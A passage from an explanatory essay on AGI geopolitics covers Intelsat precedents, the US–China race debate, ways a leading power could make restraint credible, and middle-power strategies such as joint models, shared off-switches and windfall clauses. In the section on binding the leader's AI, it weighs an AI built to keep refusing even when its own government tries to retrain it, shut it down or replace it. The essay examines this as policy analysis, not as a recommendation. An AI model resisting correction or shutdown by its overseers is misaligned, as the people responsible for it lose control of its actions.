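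So a leader did give up majority control, about three years late. But Comsat needed its partners because an international call requires a ground station at each end, whereas a project with AGI might not need any partners. Intelsat's interim terms also stayed in force until members agreed on new ones, which would give a leader that liked the old terms a reason to delay. An AGI charter could instead end the project's powers at the deadline, though someone outside the project would need the power to enforce this.

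Intelsat also shows how a leader can protect a shared system from competitors. When France and Germany wanted American rockets to launch their Symphonie satellites, the United States insisted that they not use the satellites to compete commercially with Intelsat. This encouraged Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

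An AGI project might leave no room for others to build an independent alternative, as Europe did with its Ariane rocket. A mistake in the project's charter or in its AI's values could then become permanent, which is what Bostrom feared from a bad singleton. An interim charter guards against this only if people notice the mistake before the deadline and still have the power to correct it.

### Would the plan make the race worse?

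The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei's 2024 essay within days with *The AGI Entente Delusion*, which argues that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China. Tegmark thinks we are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so everyone loses if anyone wins the race, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He wants the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and to develop AI tools that people can control.

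Suppose winning the race is worth 100 if the winner controls its AI, and losing control is worth −1,000 to everyone. If a mutual halt is worth 0, racing is better only if the chance of keeping control is above 91%. But if China would carry on alone, an American halt would not remove the danger. Tegmark's argument is therefore strongest if China would also stop, and Amodei's if it wouldn't. Since 2024, Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark's position by calling for a slower pace and an attempt at global coordination.

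Other critics focus on how China would react. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself because another's defensive measures look aggressive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

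The security dilemma is a serious problem for the entente. The plan works by making adversaries' position steadily worse, which might persuade them to attack early. *Policy on the AI Exponential* does not explain why China would wait while its position worsened.

### People who had no say

The eight countries that Forethought considers likely members have about 750 million people, or 9% of the world's population. Everyone else would have no vote in a project that might come to govern them.

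China's government had objected to such arrangements before Amodei proposed his. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. China's own restrictions on mineral exports are hard to reconcile with its opposition to such measures.

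Many governments outside both camps want something similar. In their Havana declaration of September 2023, China and the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected technological monopolies that hold back poorer countries. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for the United Nations to be at the centre of global AI governance. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that countries outside the American–Chinese contest could lose influence over the rules.

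But India and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. They may have found the American offer attractive, as Amodei would hope, or they may have feared being left out, as Gruber would expect. Because either motive could explain their signing, it is weak evidence of consent.

### How could a leader make its restraint believable?

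Promises to outsiders run into the commitment problem, since the leader may no longer need to keep them once it is strong enough. The political scientist John Ikenberry offers a partly hopeful answer in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. He argues that a victorious state can do better by accepting limits on its power than by dominating the others. After 1945, the United States tied itself to its allies through institutions such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund. This gave the allies a say and some protection against being dominated or abandoned, and gave the United States willing cooperation and an order that could last after its power had peaked. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such promises more convincingly, because other countries can see how they make decisions and try to influence the outcome.

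Randall Schweller replied in a 2001 review that institutions do little to restrain a dominant state when it matters, and that fear of the Soviet Union explains much of the allies' cooperation. The record partly supports both sides. NATO has outlived the Soviet Union by decades, but the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 without consulting its partners, and later disabled the WTO's appeal court.

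Ikenberry's leader also has reason to restrain itself because it expects to decline, which an AI leader may not. Suppose a leader could take 80 units a year by force for ten years and then only 20 a year for the next 20, or get 60 a year under agreed rules for all 30 years. It would get 1,800 under the rules and 1,200 by force. If it expected to stay dominant for all 30 years, it would expect to get 2,400 by force.

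In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could, in this harder case, reassure rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, so that those rivals don't start a preventive war. Two problems affect almost every option they consider. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and powerful. And a country's intentions can change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones.

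Spending money does little to prove a leader's good intentions. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained leader and 100 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive leader hopes to dominate everyone later. The aggressive leader will then spend any amount that the restrained one would. A useful signal has to make attacking less worthwhile, or impossible. The table lists Patell and Guest's main options.

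| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular talks | Breaking a promise damages the leader's reputation | A dominant state may not need a good reputation |
| Respect for sovereignty in AI models' rules | The models refuse to help attack another state | Users can get round refusals, and retraining can remove them |
| Limits built into AI chips | AI lacks the most threatening capabilities | The hardware may take years to develop, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
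| Officials with a record of restraint | They are less likely to order an attack | They may change or leave office |
| More power for Congress over war | A president finds it harder to attack alone | The law may not cover new kinds of attack |
| Assets in escrow | The leader loses them if it attacks | It may not miss them, or may take them back by force |
| Weapons that fire only in response to aggression | The leader can't use them to strike first | Engineers have to define aggression precisely enough for a machine |

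The congressional option shows how easily a rule can fail to cover the cases it is meant for. A 2014 bill that never became law defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not have covered a one-day attack by autonomous weapons.

Verification is the main obstacle to technical guarantees. A rival would have to confirm that the AI models it knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed. Ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. A safe model could also help build an unsafe successor, unless developers found a way to preserve the guarantee through every generation. Patell and Guest warn that such a method could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

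Escrow is more promising, because the amount held can grow with the temptation to attack. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked someone, the host could destroy the chips. But China would not be reassured if Washington could easily pressure the host, and a host that Washington couldn't pressure might seize the chips for itself. Amodei's coalition would also be trying to keep chips out of countries like that.

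Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible when a rival is uncertain. In the earlier example, war became the rival's better choice once the chance of its decline exceeded 25%. Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the leader would then get it, and an 80% chance that a leader who had it would abuse it. The combined chance is about 34%, so the rival attacks. If imperfect assurances lowered the last figure to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 21% and the rival would wait. The assurances might not have to be permanent, because the rival may expect to catch up.

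A coalition could add a restraint that the United States can't create alone. If the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines and other members ran a large share of the data centres, the United States would need their cooperation to attack. This would reassure China only if it thought that at least one member would refuse.

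## How could other countries keep their bargaining power?

Middle powers are states with substantial economies or armed forces but no leading AI industry, a definition that in practice excludes only the United States and China. A leader's promise of restraint protects them only if they can respond when the leader breaks it. To do that, they need something the leader can't easily take away, such as reliable access to the best AI, a model of their own or control over something the leader needs.

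Being a close ally of the leading country is not enough to keep bargaining power. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the strongest American models before release, but the Trump administration asked developers to stop sharing them with the institute, then withdrew the request in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

### Bargaining for access

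Days after the June order against Anthropic's models, G7 leaders discussed giving a few "trusted partners" access to the best American AI, Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the meeting produced nothing binding.

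Davidson sets out a more demanding plan in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, also published by Forethought. Middle powers would first bargain for access to AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They would then make sure that superintelligent AI will refuse to help the United States overpower them. Their leverage is that they can help the United States stay ahead of China.

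The first stage might be enough if foreign users of AI keep most of the gains, as the German firms do in Davidson's essay on growth. Suppose AI adds 100 to world income, AI companies keep part of it, and 70% of the rest goes to other countries. If the companies keep 20, other countries get 56, but if they keep 80, other countries get only 14. Competition between AI companies therefore matters as much to middle powers as access does.

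To secure access, a country could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies or support American foreign policy. Companies that are short of electricity value a host that can connect a data centre quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. But if the host seized the building, the company might already have deleted the model.

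Davidson also recommends that countries use a lot of AI, because companies would then lose more by cutting them off. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting the best AI to their governments and economies. This could make them richer, but it is a doubtful source of leverage, because a country whose hospitals and factories rely on a company's AI would usually lose more from a cut-off than the company would. Heavy use strengthens a country's bargaining position only if the country can switch suppliers.

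Davidson thinks the other supplier has to be China. If the United States refused access and China offered it, middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. Washington could respond by threatening to withdraw military protection. Taiwan, one of the countries he has in mind, can hardly side with a government that claims its territory. Keeping Chinese open-weight models ready as a backup would be less provocative but would also put less pressure on Washington.

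Much later, allies might demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States took their chips and then withdrew access. Washington would probably agree only if it badly needed the chips, so allies would have to secure that ability before the United States could make its own chips.

### Binding the leader's AI

The second stage is meant to protect middle powers even if they become very weak. At a minimum, American superintelligent AI would never attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks the United States might agree to this because it could still grow rich and defend itself, and other countries would have less reason to attack its data centres.

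But for the promise to bind the United States, the AI would have to keep refusing even if the government tried to retrain it, switch it off, build a stronger replacement or bomb the computers it ran on. The United States would in effect have to hand military and political power to AI permanently. Other countries would also have to verify that no combination of people and other AI systems could overcome the AI, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

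One version of *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests limiting the commitment to two years. That might cover the period when AI improves mainly through better software. After that, progress should depend more on chips, and the middle powers' place in the supply chain would give them more leverage. This is risky because the leader could use the two years to design replacements for the machines it now buys from them.

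Middle powers can make smaller demands now, such as access to the rules that govern AI models in the American government. They could also press for military AI that obeys international law. Davidson wants them to start early because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. He acknowledges that strengthening more countries could make war or reckless competition more likely, and that alerting governments to superintelligence might make it arrive sooner.

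### A joint model for $500 billion

If middle powers can't rely on access, they could build a leading model together. The policy researcher Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. His main items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
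| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting or taking over computers until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht assumes that the project needs chips with about as much computing power as one major American developer now plans to add. He says his numbers might be off by a lot but should be the right order of magnitude. Chinese developers have reported final training runs that cost only a few million dollars, but those figures leave out the cost of experiments and of the AI agents that help with research.

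The European Union, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely founders, could afford $125 billion a year, about 0.5% of their combined output. But they have committed much less so far. Canada announced an investment of $1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. At a Paris conference in December, 80 companies presented projects worth a little over €3 billion in total, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

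Leicht thinks the project might deploy a leading model within about two years if things went well. It would first need American chips, and would progress much more slowly without American coding agents. Washington could block access to both, or offer individual members a good deal to leave. Members would respond by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines and materials. He hopes that Nvidia, which needs those supplies and wants more customers, would then lobby for the project. Making this threat would use up the coalition's best leverage on a single plan.

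He doesn't expect governments to try. Cautious treasuries would have to risk a huge sum on a technology that many still consider speculative, and support could fade as AI became less popular. He also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. He has since said that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost, which would double it in two and a half years.

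Leicht rejects the cheaper option of building a model that stays a few months behind the best. He thinks second-best won't be good enough if the United States keeps the best AI to itself, and if it doesn't, countries can buy the best. This seems too strict, because a slightly worse model could keep hospitals and tax offices running during a cut-off, and even a modest alternative greatly reduces a supplier's leverage. But he is right that such a model would offer little protection if a few months' lead became decisive.

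### Partial independence

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a less ambitious approach called modular sovereignty. Middle powers would pool what needs scale, such as computing power and large training runs, but each country would decide how to use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and ports, where a buyer may care more about who controls the system than about its price. They would still buy American AI and use Chinese open-weight models where it was safe.

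This would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Brookings suggests using government purchasing to fill part of the gap. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. If they reserved 1% of that for AI from member countries, suppliers could count on €20 billion a year, twice the public money available for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories".

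The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028. Japan's Noetra project plans to build an AI model for robots by about 2030, but it will train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still interfere. The United States might also impose tariffs or use its military alliances to discourage members. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

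Leicht and Davidson favour threatening to withhold supplies, but Brookings advises against it because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. China won concessions by restricting mineral exports in 2025, but it doesn't rely on American troops for its defence. For countries that do, a threat is probably a last resort. They can still keep that option open by refusing to sell the companies that make critical parts.

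In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) explain how such countries could divide the work. They compared seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven measures of AI governance. The EU leads on five of the seven governance measures but is weak in nine of the eleven production layers. Taiwan leads in chip manufacturing but is weak on every governance measure. García-Herrero and Dutta therefore recommend that each country specialise, as European countries did when they built Airbus, and that all share enough computing power to keep essential services running if a supplier cuts them off.

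They compare this shared capacity to a spare wheel. It wouldn't make the coalition independent, but it would let members survive a cut-off long enough to negotiate. Rules without this capacity are much weaker, because a regulator can keep a company out of a market but can't make it stay. The proposal that middle powers admit only AI that passes safety tests, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), has the same limit. It could influence companies that want customers in those countries, but not a government that wants to withhold a model.

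Specialisation also makes members depend on one another. If five countries each had an independent 90% chance of staying, the chance that all five stayed would be 59%. A binding pact against separate deals would help, partly by defeating divide-and-conquer offers. But García-Herrero and Dutta leave open how to stop a member from keeping its computers to itself once it has enough.

### Computing power with many off-switches

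A proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence" goes much further. It builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by having countries agree in advance how to stop a dangerous project. A new international organisation would gather most advanced AI chips at a few monitored sites and develop the strongest AI there. It would watch how members used this AI, share the resulting technology and divide computing power partly by population and need.

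If a member misused AI, the organisation could restrict its access to models or computing power. Members could also switch off the sites remotely, perhaps with only 30% in favour. As a last resort, a single country could bomb a site, so the sites would be far from cities.

The off-switches and the threat of bombing are meant to restrain the organisation as well as its members. Suppose it has 20 members and any six together can use the switch. If each has a 50% chance of recognising a real danger and acting, at least six will act 98% of the time, compared with 41% if the switch needed a majority of eleven. If each has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse the switch, at least six will want to only about 1% of the time. But these figures assume that countries act independently, which they don't, and a great power with five loyal allies would control the switch.

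The switch would also become harder to use as people came to rely on the AI. If shutting down a site would shut down their own hospitals, members might hesitate even in a real emergency. Six members that could manage without the AI might threaten a shutdown to extract money from the others. Bombing is an even less equal check, because few countries could hit a well-defended site and fewer would risk attacking a nuclear power. The organisation's staff would also have the best AI, and might hide how they used it.

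*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give control to the United States and China as the initial members of an executive council. Each would check compliance for itself. Both are more likely to accept this than a switch that six smaller countries could use against them, but middle powers would have little formal say.

Supporters of multi-sovereign deterrence want European states to start a coalition that would warn in advance that some kinds of AI development threaten its members. The coalition could escalate from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and eventually missile strikes. The proposal's author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. That doubt seems justified, since a country that threatened American data centres could lose its main ally and start the war it hoped to prevent. Negotiations would also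 take time. The European Coal and Steel Community, the model for the organisation's early government, took just over two years to go from announcement to operation, even with only six members.

Monitoring also gets harder as AI needs fewer chips. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need fewer than 4,000 in three years. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists such efficiency gains, along with failures to control hardware, among the developments that could make restraint impossible. It recommends that the United States and China start building trust by telling each other where their major data centres are.

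### Promises to share the wealth

A leader could also promise other countries part of its gains. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1% of world output. That threshold is now about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company earns. Companies may be willing to sign today because they will probably never earn enough to have to pay.

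If a company's profits reached 5% of world output and it gave away half of the portion above 1%, it would pay out 2% of world output. At today's output, that is roughly $290 a year for every person on Earth.

A court could make an ordinary company keep this promise, but the company's government could change the law, seize the company or forbid payments abroad. A treaty would legally bind the government, though a dominant state could ignore it. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention required companies mining the deep seabed to share technology with poorer countries. In 1994, before any commercial mining had begun, governments removed that duty to satisfy richer countries. The United States still hasn't ratified the convention, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining outside the convention's system.

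Owning shares in AI companies is safer than holding a promise, but only if the leader can't take the shares. Western governments were able to freeze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 because the money was within their reach. A country that lives on payments from abroad may also be rich but have no influence over what the leader does. A promise is more likely to survive a large shift in power if the recipients can still withhold something the leader wants.

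### Which of these can wait?

The table compares the strategies. The likely responses are guesses, since no middle power has fully tried any of them.

| Strategy | Main cost | Time needed | Leader's likely response | Needed before the gap opens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access deals | Data centres and political support | Months to sign, years to build | Agrees, but keeps the power to withdraw access | Mostly, while allies are still useful |
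| Binding the leader's AI | Diplomatic effort | Must be ready before superintelligence | Refuses permanent limits | Yes |
| Joint leading model | About $500 billion | About two years if all goes well | Blocks chips and buys off members | Yes |
| Partial independence | Several hundred billion dollars | Until about 2028–2030 | Applies tariffs and pressure through alliances | Mostly, though a late backup still helps |
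| Collective off-switches | Giving up national control of most computing power | Probably years | Refuses unless it fears losing the race | Yes |
| Benefit-sharing | Little for recipients | Quick to sign, slow to pay | Promises freely and may not pay | Yes, with a way to enforce it |

All of these options work better early, which fits the RAND simulations, in which acting sooner usually mattered more than acting more forcefully. But several can't be ready soon. A joint project that began in 2027 might have a leading model in 2029, which would be too late if an intelligence explosion came first. Middle powers therefore can't rely on an expensive plan alone, and may do better to secure access now while they build a fallback.

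Governments have so far mostly issued statements. Twenty countries and the EU called for controls on the most powerful AI models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Canada, five other countries and ten companies then endorsed a declaration on AI safety, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

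Countries can make some preparations without anyone's permission. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends combining negotiated access with open-weight models, domestic computers to run them and better basic cybersecurity. A government can download a model and train people to use it within months. It should also test whether its essential services can switch to that model, because they may have to switch with little warning.
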